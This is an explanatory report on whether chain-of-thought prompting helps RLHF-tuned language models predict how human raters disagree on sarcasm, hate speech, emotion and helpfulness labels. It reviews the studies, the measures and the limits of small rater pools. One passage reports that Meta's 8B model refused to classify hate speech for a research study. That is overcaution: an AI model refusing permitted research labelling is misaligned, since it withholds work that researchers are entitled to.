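# Does chain-of-thought prompting bring RLHF-trained models closer to human perspectives, and do reasoning examples in the prompt strengthen the effect?

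## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. It became known for its use on arithmetic and logic problems, where an answer is right or wrong. Researchers have since tried it on questions that divide people, such as whether a post is hateful, whether a reply is sarcastic, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. These questions have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of raters, the people they recruit to label or score the items.

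This report uses one item from a sarcasm dataset as an example throughout. In it, you walk into a room, Steve says "hi!", and you reply "hi". Four raters scored how sarcastic the reply was from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2 (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). An item's rater distribution is the share of raters who chose each score. Here, half chose 1, a quarter chose 2 and a quarter chose 3. A model that answers "1" gives the most common score but doesn't reflect the half of the raters who chose 2 or 3.

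In 2025 a team that worked on this dataset wrote that chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting "helps steer RLHF models toward human perspectives". RLHF models are, roughly, chatbots that developers have tuned on people's preferences between answers. The team added that raters' short explanations, when placed in a prompt, resemble fuller examples of reasoning. Together the two remarks suggest that a model's answers will come closer to people's if it is prompted to reason and shown people's reasons.

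### Where the claim comes from

The setting was LeWiDi-2025 ("Learning with Disagreements"), a competition in which fifteen teams submitted predictions on the same data. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, a system had to predict the rater distribution and the label that each rater chose. For Steve's "hi", it had to predict the half-and-two-quarters split and that rater A813 gave a 3.

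The DeMeVa team, from Utrecht University, came second overall. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team prompted a model with ten items and one rater's scores for them, then asked it to guess the same rater's score for a new item. They combined the guesses for all of an item's raters into a predicted distribution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. In the paraphrase and inference datasets, the raters had also written short reasons for their labels. Adding these reasons to the examples improved some predictions but not others.

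The team brought up CoT prompting only when interpreting this result. They wrote that the benefit of explanations "may complement" the findings of Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They conceded that an explanation has only one reasoning step, but thought it could still count as "analogous to more complex reasoning examples". They made this suggestion in passing. The paper is mostly about how to choose examples, and its conclusion does not return to the point.

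Three propositions are folded together here, and each could be true without the others:

- CoT prompting moves RLHF models closer to human raters.
- Reasoning examples in the prompt amplify an effect.
- A short explanation works like a longer reasoning trace (the reasoning text that a model writes, or sees in its prompt, before an answer).

The effect that the DeMeVa team described as "amplified by reasoning examples" is the benefit of one way of choosing the ten examples in the prompt. Because the phrase appears next to a sentence about CoT, it is easy to misread as a claim that reasoning examples strengthen the effect of CoT. The team compared two ways of choosing examples. One picks items whose wording resembles the new item. The other, stratified label-based sampling, ignores wording and keeps the scores in roughly the proportions of the rater's whole record, so a rater who gives a 1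 half the time appears in the prompt with about five 1s. The team called the improvement from stratified sampling a "calibration effect" and explained it by saying that models keep their guesses within the range of labels they see. Their results include no condition in which a model reasons before it answers, and the sample prompt in their appendix ends with an empty label field for the model to fill in.

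The study they cite, by Ni and colleagues, compared RLHF models with and without CoT, and prompts with and without rated examples, meaning items shown with their human labels. The rated examples that Ni and colleagues print for hate speech contain a post and the share of raters who called it hateful, but no reasoning. So neither team measured whether examples of reasoning make CoT work better.

Ni and colleagues use "steering" for the rated examples and treat reasoning as a separate factor. They report that CoT improves "disagreement modeling" in RLHF models, meaning the prediction of how raters split. The phrase about human perspectives is the DeMeVa team's paraphrase. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the narrower wording in the conference version, published in March under the same title.

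### RLHF, RLVR and the models behind the labels

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's choices between alternative answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good a piece of text is with a single number. The first model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

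Suppose a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A chatbot could tell the user to stop overthinking it, or it could acknowledge the stress and suggest one quick practice run. If people mostly choose the warmer answer, the reward model learns to score warmth higher, and the chatbot's answers gradually become warmer.

The single number gives some reason to worry about RLHF models in particular. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that methods of this kind assume a model should fit the average human preference, and so treat variation between people as noise. They also present early evidence that standard tuning can narrow the spread of a model's answers relative to a population's. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity where raters had split, and attributed this to a reliance on common sense, "possibly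 induced by RLHF". If CoT prompting corrected some of that, it would be an easy fix because it needs no retraining.

RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, if a question asks how many tennis balls Roger has after starting with five and buying two cans of three, a program can reward "11" and give nothing for any other answer. The method suits mathematics and code, and heavy use of it produced reasoning models that write long traces before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1. It is harder to apply to Steve's "hi", which has no comparable answer for a program to check.

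The two labels cover overlapping training methods. Ni and colleagues compared five RLHF models with five RLVR models of matching size. Their smallest RLHF model was Tülu 3.1 8B, which they chose because Meta's own 8B model refused to classify hate speech. But the Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, ends with a small RLVR stage of about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 finished its training on a mixture of checkable problems and ordinary preference rewards, and four of the five RLVR models are smaller models distilled from R1, that is, trained to imitate its output. So "RLHF model" here means a model tuned on human preferences and not further trained to produce long reasoning, and "RLVR model" means one whose training centred on checkable answers and which usually reasons at length first. The study therefore compares two styles of finished model and cannot isolate the effect of any single part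 of their training.

### Reasoning on request, and learning from examples

Chain-of-thought prompting can be zero-shot or few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples, such as "Think step by step, then say how sarcastic the reply 'hi' is." A few-shot prompt also contains worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model follows the same pattern in its answer. For arithmetic, a worked example would show that two cans of three balls make six balls, and that five plus six is eleven. The prompt would then ask a new question about a cafeteria's apples.

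Ni and colleagues used an instruction to elicit CoT, asking the model for "careful reasoning" about how clear or ambiguous the post was, and then the prediction. In the condition without CoT, they told the model to omit explanations and give only a percentage. This comparison is harder to make with newer models because, as Lambert notes, reasoning models, which spread from the end of 2024, write a long chain of thought before every answer and no longer need the phrase "think step by step".

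Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The DeMeVa team's sample prompt gives the model ten items with one rater's scores and asks it to predict the same rater's score for an eleventh. In one item, Steve turns up in a red tank top, green shorts and yellow sneakers, and someone asks whether he has been to a yard sale. The rater gave that question a 5.

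Examples of this kind can carry different amounts of information, which matters when comparing explanations with reasoning traces. The yard-sale item could appear with only its label, 5, or with a rater explanation, such as "5, because the question mocks his clothes" (invented here, since the sarcasm data contain no explanations). It could also appear with a full reasoning trace, which would cover whether the question might be sincere, the clashing colours and how rude friends usually are to each other before reaching 5. The explanation gives a reason for the verdict, while the trace also includes the alternatives considered. Only experiments can establish whether a model uses that extra information.

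### Why the raters differ

Differences between raters would not be worth predicting if they came only from carelessness. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Such differences can arise because an item is ambiguous, a rater is unsure, two people sincerely disagree, or several labels are correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The differing views of Steve's "hi" could plausibly all be right, since one rater reads an ordinary greeting, another hears a flat echo of Steve's enthusiasm, and nothing in the item settles which reading is correct.

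Real data mixes the two kinds of difference. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace the variation in human labels to ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. We can't tell from the four numbers for "hi" whether the person who gave a 3 took it as mockery or clicked the wrong box. A model that reproduced the distribution perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in it.

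### Three meanings of "toward human perspectives"

The phrase "closer to human perspectives" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects how one should read almost every experiment on the subject. It can mean that a model gets better at predicting how people answer, that it gets better at answering as a given person or group would, or that its own answers come to match people's.

With Steve's "hi", prediction means stating that about half the raters will say 1. Answering as someone means giving a 3 when told to respond as a rater who hears sarcasm everywhere. The model's own answers match the raters' if it answers 1 about half the time, and 2 or 3 the rest of the time, when simply asked how sarcastic the reply is. Sorensen and colleagues call the second ability steerable pluralism, which is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective the model is told to take. They call the third distributional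 pluralism, which means the model is as likely to give each answer as a specified population is.

The study behind the CoT claim is about prediction. Ni and colleagues asked models for the share of raters who would apply a label and deliberately left out information about the raters, so the models had no specific perspective to take up. The DeMeVa team's task is closer to answering as a particular person, because each prompt contains one person's record. But the template tells the model that it is an expert in "guessing my response", so the task is still to predict that person's response.

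A model can get better at one of these abilities and worse at the other, so testing only one of them can give the wrong idea of whether a change brings the model closer to people. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of models on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Each pair had a base model, which had only been through its initial training on text, and a version that had also been through post-training, the later tuning that often includes RLHF. The post-trained models generally did better when asked directly for the distribution of answers, but the base models did better in every pair when the models answered as individual survey participants and the researchers counted up the answers. For the largest pair, from the Olmo 3 family, post-training cut the error of the direct predictions from 0.223 to 0.185, on a scale where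 0 is a perfect match, and raised the error of the simulated answers from 0.274 to 0.427.

A language model can apparently predict people's opinions accurately without sharing them. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. One model's advice followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) still recovered the side the model itself took with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. Reasoning could make such a model better at predicting human raters' answers without changing the side it takes.

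## How closeness to human raters is measured

Studies of rater disagreement usually summarize a model's performance in one or two numbers, and which model looks closer to people can depend on the measure used. Suppose researchers ask five raters whether the reply "hi" to Steve was sarcastic, and three say yes and two say no. The share of raters who say yes is p, here 0.6, and a model's prediction of that share is p̂ ("p-hat"). For a yes/no question like this one, the variance, p(1 − p), measures how divided the raters are. It is 0 when they all agree, 0.25 when they split evenly, and 0.24 in this example.

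Suppose one model predicts 0.9 and another predicts 0.55. The first has missed most of the disagreement and the second is almost right, but some measures give the two nearly the same score.

| Measure | Model predicting 0.9 | Model predicting 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Correct | Correct |
| Variance (raters: 0.24) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Absolute gap | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.60 | 0.10 |
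| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.04 |

### Majority labels and gaps

The majority label depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so both models are scored as correct. Over a whole dataset, researchers summarise performance on majority labels with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that match the majority, and recall is the share of the majority's yes answers that the model also labels yes. F1 is useful when one label is rare. If few posts contain hate speech, a model that labels every post harmless can be right about most posts, but its F1 is zero because it finds no hate speech. Ni and colleagues leave out items where p or p̂ is exactly 0.5, since these have no majority.

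The absolute gap, |p − p̂|, clearly separates the two models. Ni and colleagues average it over all items and call the result DistAlign, for "distributional alignment", which is confusing because lower is better. The measure comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared models' predictions with opinion surveys. For a question with several answers, it is half the sum of the absolute differences for all the answers. On a yes/no item, the differences for "yes" and "no" are equal, so half their sum is |p − p̂|. Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions about irony with the Manhattan distance, which is the same sum without the halving, and this is the only reason its values in the table are twice as large.

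### Finding the items that divide people

A model can have a small average gap and still fail to predict which items people will disagree about. Predicting disagreement matters if, say, a company wants software to label the easy posts and send the contested ones to people. VarCorr, short for variance correlation, measures how well a model does this. For each item, Ni and colleagues calculate the raters' variance, p(1 − p), and the model's, p̂(1 − p̂), then take the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the model's variance rises in step with the raters' and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

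VarCorr can be high even when the predicted distribution is wrong, because correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted variances match the raters' in size. In a two-item example from Ni and colleagues, the true shares are 0.4 and 0.5, and a model predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The raters' variances are 0.24 and 0.25, and the model's are 0.09 and 0.16. Both rise from the first item to the second, so VarCorr is 1, even though the model is off by 0.3 each time and predicts clear majorities where the raters were split. With only two items, any prediction that orders the variances correctly scores 1, but a model can underestimate disagreement across a thousand items and still score well. Variance also doesn't show which answer the majority chose. If 20% of raters say yes and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16.

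The gap has the opposite weakness, because it can be smaller for predictions that put the items in the wrong order. In another of their cases, the true shares are 0.33 and 0.4. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.33 reverse the order, so VarCorr is −1, but their average gap is 0.07. The average gap is larger, at 0.09, for predictions of 0.15 and 0.4, even though they get the order right and have a VarCorr of 1.

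A model can also get a small gap by answering near 0.5 every time. This matters for the high-disagreement subset, the items on which between a third and a half of raters chose the minority label. There p always lies between 0.33 and 0.67, so a program that ignored the text and always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.17. When Ni and colleagues asked language models for a percentage, the average gaps on this subset, taken across model sizes, ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the prompt. All of these averages are worse than the result of always answering 0.5. If a change to the prompt lowers the gap here, the model may have become better at spotting what divides people, or it may just be answering closer to 0.5 on everything. VarCorr helps distinguish the two because it gives no credit for constant hedging, but Ni and colleagues report it only for random samples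 of 1,000 items per dataset, not for the high-disagreement items.

A training experiment by Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows that a model can get better at matching raters' label distributions without getting better at identifying ambiguous items. Kohli trained a small language model on inference items that each had 100 labels. Softening every training label by the same amount brought the model's predicted distributions closer to the raters', but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' stayed between 0.45 and 0.49. Training on the real rater distributions raised the correlation to 0.64.

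### Scales and multiple labels

On the six-point scale that Steve's actual raters used, predicting a 6 for someone who gave a 3 is a worse mistake than predicting a 4. Suppose the raters gave 1, 1, 2 and 3, and two models predict this distribution correctly except that one moves the quarter who gave a 3 to 4 and the other moves them to 6. The Manhattan distance is 0.5 for both models. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes the order of the scores into account. It is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps. That gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the first model and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase data. Earlier editions of their competition used cross-entropy, which they dropped because it behaves in counterintuitive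 ways. For instance, it isn't zero for a perfect prediction if the raters disagree.

For labels without an order, such as entailment, neutral and contradiction, many studies borrow measures from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a human distribution p and a model's distribution q is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the labels. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that even one rater chose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m:

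JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the two are easy to mix up. For the model that predicted 0.9 in the example, the divergence is 0.09 and the distance is 0.30.

### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

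All these measures need a predicted distribution, and researchers have three common ways of getting one from a language model.

- **Verbalized probability.** The prompt asks for a percentage, such as the share of raters who would call the reply sarcastic, and the model writes "60%".
- **Repeated sampling.** The prompt asks for a single label, and researchers run it many times. If 6 of 10 answers are yes, p̂ is 0.6.
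- **First-token probability.** A model chooses each piece of text, or token, by giving every candidate a score. Researchers look up the scores for the possible answers at the point where the answer would begin, and convert them to probabilities. If z(k) is the score for answer k, its probability is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the allowed answers, as *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) sets out. The model doesn't have to write anything.

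Ni and colleagues compared verbalized probabilities with repeated sampling in 120 settings, covering four model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with and without rated examples. Verbalized probabilities did better on VarCorr in 95.0% of the settings, on the gap for random items in 92.5%, and on the gap for high-disagreement items in 98.3%. They did better on majority-label F1 in only 28.3%.

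Part of this result comes from the wording of the prompts. Ni and colleagues collected samples by asking for the label that raters were *most likely* to give. A model that correctly predicts that 60% of raters will say yes should therefore answer yes all ten times, which makes p̂ equal to 1 and the gap 0.4. This prompt works for predicting majorities but is almost bound to hide disagreement. Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate. Even if each answer perfectly imitated a random rater, ten draws from a 60–40 split would miss the true share by 0.12 on average.

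First-token probabilities have done badly at this task. Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' first-token probabilities didn't match that bias, though their stated percentages were much closer. On opinion questions, GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated the distribution and 0.550 when the researchers read it from the first token. Giving every answer the same probability would have had an error of 0.363. First-token readings are also awkward to combine with CoT prompting, because the model's response then begins with reasoning instead of an answer.

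Work from 2026 mostly agrees that stated distributions match people better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found this for most general-purpose models, but not for models tuned on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated the distribution. According to Pham, Qu and colleagues in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, each method has faults: token scores can shift with trivial changes in formatting, sampling takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to the prompt, and stated distributions are often miscalibrated.

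More seriously, verbalized probabilities may not describe what the model itself would answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict how particular countries had answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the top answer in the stated distribution differed from the top answer by first-token probability, the one the model would normally give. Stated distributions also tend to be flat, which can make a model look closer to human raters than it is, as a constant 0.5 can. Of 66 countries and regions, the second-best match for OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distributions was Mongolia, where answers happened to be spread almost evenly. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

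Verbalized probability therefore suits a test of prediction, but not a test of the model's own answers.

### What four or five raters can establish

The human ratings are uncertain too. If 60% of a large population would call Steve's "hi" sarcastic, the share among five randomly chosen raters will differ from 0.60 by 0.17 on average. In 32% of such samples, most of the raters will say it isn't sarcastic. A model that matched the population's share exactly would still show an average gap of 0.17 on items like this one. With 100 raters, the average gap falls to 0.04.

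ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item, shows how much the number of raters matters. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built most of it from inference items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed. With 100 new raters, the majority label changed for 25% of the items from one source and 32% from another. For one item, raters judged whether a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said it did. Of the new raters, 93 said that it might or might not be true, and 7 agreed with the old majority. Even 100 labels leave some noise. When Nie and colleagues collected a second set of 100 from different people, the two sets differed by a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.04 to 0.07.

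The high-disagreement subset has the same problem, because Ni and colleagues also selected items on which a handful of raters had split. Some of those items would probably look much less divided with more raters. A model that predicted 7% for the headphones item would be right about the larger group but have a gap of 0.53 against the original five raters. To guard against careless labels, Ni and colleagues kept only items with at least four raters and, for the high-disagreement subset, required at least two dissenters, since two people are much less likely than one to click the wrong button. But these rules don't correct for chance in which four or five people saw the item.

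Having few raters probably distorts VarCorr more than it distorts the gap. Kohli ranked items by the entropy of their labels, which like variance is highest when raters split evenly, and checked how well small groups of raters reproduced the ranking from all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three raters, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. So a model that predicted the 100-rater values perfectly would score only 0.44 against three raters. These figures may not carry over to other data, because ChaosNLI consists largely of contested items. But they suggest that the highest VarCorr Ni and colleagues report for a language model, 0.46, is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

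Nobody yet knows exactly where that maximum lies. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tries to estimate a related limit for GoEmotions, the source of three of Ni and colleagues' five datasets. GoEmotions averages 3.41 raters per item, and the task is to guess the label given by one randomly chosen rater. The best strategy is to guess the most common label, but when raters split 3–2, that guess is wrong 40% of the time. Inoshita estimated how much of an existing classifier's error was unavoidable in this sense. Depending on the statistical method, the estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error would remain however good the model became.

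## What step-by-step prompting does to predictions of rater disagreement

The evidence that CoT prompting brings RLHF models closer to human raters comes mostly from one study by Ni and colleagues, who tested whether models predict the split among raters more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. The models usually did, though by a small margin. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives this result less prominence. It concludes in its abstract that language models struggle to predict disagreement, and doesn't mention CoT there.

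### The questions and the prompts

Ni and colleagues turned three datasets into five yes/no questions. In HelpSteer2, raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. In the Gab Hate Corpus, raters labelled posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. In GoEmotions, raters tagged Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Ni and colleagues turned this last task into three questions: whether raters would find a positive emotion in a comment, a negative one, or an ambiguous one such as surprise.

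For each question, the evaluation used 1,000 random items and a high-disagreement subset of 200. Every rater gave the same label on many of the random items, so these test whether a model can distinguish easy items from contested ones. The high-disagreement subset tests whether a model detects actual disagreement.

The five RLHF models were Tülu 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They came out in late 2024 and early 2025.

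The prompt for Gab repeats the raters' guidelines, which list assaults on human dignity, calls for violence and offensive language. It warns the model that raters may disagree if a post is ambiguous or if people differ about how severe it is, and tells it to consider the cultural, social and linguistic context. Then it asks what share of raters would call the post hate speech. A similar prompt for Steve's "hi" would include the raters' instructions and a warning that people may hear the tone differently, then ask what share of raters would call the reply sarcastic.

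The prompts with and without CoT differ only at the end, where the model must either give just a number, such as 0.3, or reason about the post first.

It wasn't obvious in advance whether step-by-step prompting would improve the predictions. Reasoning might help a model compare several opinions before it settles on a number. But Ni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that deliberation can make judgments worse when the criteria are hard to put into words. Sarcasm is a good example, because few people could write down the rule they use to recognize it.

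### How often CoT helped, and by how much

The study made 50 matched comparisons of RLHF models with and without CoT, one for each combination of five models, five questions, and prompts with or without rated examples. The models did better with CoT in 64% of comparisons on VarCorr, 66% on majority-label F1, 72% on the gap for random items, and 70% on the gap for high-disagreement items. All four results had p-values below 0.01 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference as well as its direction.

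These p-values are probably too low. The test treats the 50 comparisons as independent, but they reuse the same five models, and three of the five questions are about Reddit comments from the same dataset. If you count wins and ignore the size of the differences, the VarCorr result is 32 out of 50. A fair coin flipped 50 times would come up heads at least 32 times about 3% of the time.

The win rates also don't show how much CoT helped. The table gives average scores across the five models for prompts without rated examples, with each arrow going from the score without CoT to the score with it. Higher is better for VarCorr, and lower is better for the gaps.

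| Question | VarCorr | Gap, random items | Gap, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer (HelpSteer2) | 0.143 → 0.177 | 0.254 → 0.250 | 0.233 → 0.207 |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 0.362 → 0.363 | 0.229 → 0.203 | 0.272 → 0.202 |
| Positive emotion | 0.183 → 0.192 | 0.249 → 0.226 | 0.294 → 0.237 |
| Negative emotion | 0.337 → 0.329 | 0.265 → 0.246 | 0.279 → 0.217 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.096 → 0.116 | 0.273 → 0.252 | 0.223 → 0.193 |

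(The paper's own summary table has the HelpSteer2 and Gab figures for high-disagreement items the wrong way round, so a reader who looks there will find the fall from 0.272 to 0.202 under HelpSteer2. The averages here come from the model-by-model results, which agree with the win rates that Ni and colleagues report.)

The clearest improvement is on the high-disagreement items, where the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.21 on average across the five questions. With five raters, each accounts for 0.20, so the average error fell from about 1.3 raters to just over one. CoT reduced the gap in 24 of the 25 comparisons behind these averages, but in only 11 of the 25 comparisons where the prompt also contained rated examples.

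The averages combine very different results from individual models. On HelpSteer2, nearly all the improvement on high-disagreement items came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose gap fell from 0.294 to 0.170. The three smaller models improved by about 0.01 or less, and DeepSeek-V3 got slightly worse. On Gab, all five models improved by at least 0.04.

CoT raised VarCorr, which measures how well a model predicts which items raters disagree on, by only 0.01 on average. On three of the five questions, the best score came from a model without CoT. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest score overall, 0.461 on Gab without CoT, but dropped to 0.398 with it. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3 improved with CoT on all five questions, rising from 0.288 to 0.381 on Gab.

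CoT may bring predictions closer to the raters' without making them better at picking out contested items simply because it makes models more cautious, which is enough to shrink the gap on high-disagreement items. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because it would widen the gap on items where raters were unanimous, and the gap on random items fell too. CoT also seems to have corrected some predictions that were on the wrong side of 0.5. The average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.373 on Gab, though it fell from 0.718 to 0.677 on HelpSteer2. Separating the two effects would require knowing how far the average prediction was from 0.5 with and without CoT, which Ni and colleagues don't report.

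Even with CoT, the models did worse on high-disagreement items than a program that always answers 0.5. The difference is large on GoEmotions, which has at most five raters per comment. Every comment in its high-disagreement subsets must have split 3–2 or 2–2, so the program would be off by at most 0.10. The models with CoT were off by 0.19 to 0.24 on average, about twice as much.

### Training on human labels usually helped more

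Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large, to predict the share of raters who said yes. Both are encoders, language models that read a text and output a number or a category instead of writing a reply. They learned from human labels for 2,000 items from Gab, 2,000 from GoEmotions and 1,250 from HelpSteer2.

On four of the five questions, DeBERTa, which was trained on a few thousand labelled items, identified contested items better than any of the large models, with or without reasoning. Its VarCorr was 0.554 on Gab and 0.530 on negative emotion, while the large models with CoT averaged 0.363 and 0.329.

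The encoders' strongest-looking result, on HelpSteer2, probably reflects a failure to learn the task. ModernBERT had a gap of 0.094 on the high-disagreement items, compared with 0.170 for the best large model with CoT. But its VarCorr on the random HelpSteer2 items was 0.003, so it had learned essentially nothing about which pairs of answers divide people. Its F1 was 0.559, well below the 0.677 that the large models averaged with CoT. Most likely, it stayed near 0.5 for everything, which produces a small gap on a subset made up of evenly split items.

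The opposite happened on Gab. DeBERTa was the best model at identifying contested posts, but its gap on the high-disagreement posts was 0.256, only slightly better than the large models' average without CoT (0.272) and clearly worse than their average with it (0.202). DeBERTa had probably learned from its training data that few posts are hateful, so it gave low percentages even to the contested ones. These two cases are a good reason to distrust the high-disagreement gap when it is the only measure that improves, and it is the measure that improved most with CoT.

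Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similar advantage for training on human labels when they tested newer models on GoEmotions. They sampled 40 answers per comment from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and compared the distribution over all 28 labels with the raters'. These four models were further from the raters (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.45 to 0.59) than RoBERTa, a small encoder trained on the dataset (0.30). Their uncertainty also correlated less with the raters' (0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa). Some of RoBERTa's lead may come from having seen test comments during training, since the researchers don't report whether the 2,000 they used were excluded from its training data.

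### Reasoning was not the only difference between the prompts

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues argue that their design gives unbiased estimates of the causal effect of reasoning because they tested every combination of model size, rated examples and method of reading out the distribution. This rules out some explanations, such as the benefit coming from using CoT mainly with the larger models, but it doesn't rule out differences between the two prompts themselves.

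The CoT prompt includes instructions both to reason and to focus on how clear or ambiguous the post is. A model that has just written a paragraph about ambiguity may give a less extreme number because of that focus rather than the reasoning itself. If so, a prompt without CoT that ended "pay particular attention to ambiguity" might do as well, and a CoT prompt that contained only "think step by step" might do worse, but neither prompt was tested.

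Both prompts also include a reminder that raters may disagree. Ni and colleagues added it because they thought earlier researchers had underestimated language models by asking for a label without mentioning disagreement. This was a sensible way to find out what the models can do, but it means the study measures the effect of reasoning only on models already reminded that people differ. It doesn't show whether CoT would lead a model to consider other people's views unprompted.

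The models' reasoning could help explain why CoT helps, but Ni and colleagues read it mainly to compare RLHF models with RLVR models. They looked at 40 Gab posts on which DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 disagreed most. V3's reasoning often covered how people from different backgrounds might react, for instance that people on the political left might take offence at a post about tech companies plotting to steal an election for the left.

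Other predictions seem to depend more on the surface of the text. A trace can discuss several points of view and still end in a number that barely reflects them. RLHF models tended to give higher hate speech scores to posts with exclamation marks or words in capitals. For a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA", an RLHF model with CoT predicted that 60% of raters would call it hate speech, and none did. For a post that mocked Muslims without vulgar language, the prediction was 30% and the true share was 75%.

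### Does CoT undo something that RLHF does?

The DeMeVa team's phrase "helps steer RLHF models toward human perspectives" suggests that RLHF had moved the models away from those perspectives and reasoning moved them back. Testing this would require comparing base models with their RLHF versions, each with and without CoT. If CoT reduced the gap by 0.05 in both, the benefit would not depend on RLHF. Ni and colleagues didn't test base models. Their only other group was the RLVR models, which have had extra training of a different kind and so can't show what the models were like before RLHF.

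Grief-Albert and colleagues did test base models, but they didn't compare prompts with and without CoT. Because a base model's outputs vary a lot, they averaged several predictions for each question. As described earlier, post-training made the largest Olmo 3 model better at predicting survey answers. It also helped Qwen3-14B, whose error fell from 0.236 to 0.213, while the error of the smaller Olmo 3 model rose slightly, from 0.278 to 0.285. On these questions, which were all about economics, post-training mostly improved predictions. If that also holds for hate speech and emotions, CoT slightly improved models that already predicted fairly well, rather than repairing harm done by post-training.

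Post-training does seem to hurt a model's ability to produce varied answers, as opposed to predicting them, even without RLHF. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to choose between options with given probabilities and measured how far 200 answers strayed from those probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the version with RLHF. For Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with no RLHF stage, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a model from each stage of training, the error rose at every stage, from 0.236 to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after RLVR.

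The models that Ni and colleagues call RLHF models went through different mixtures of these stages. Tülu's training included some RLVR. Qwen2.5 7B is a smaller relative of two of the models in the study, and Jang and colleagues describe its training as a multi-stage process that includes direct preference optimization, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. The result may well apply to any chat model that doesn't reason at length by default, as the study doesn't show that it is specific to RLHF.

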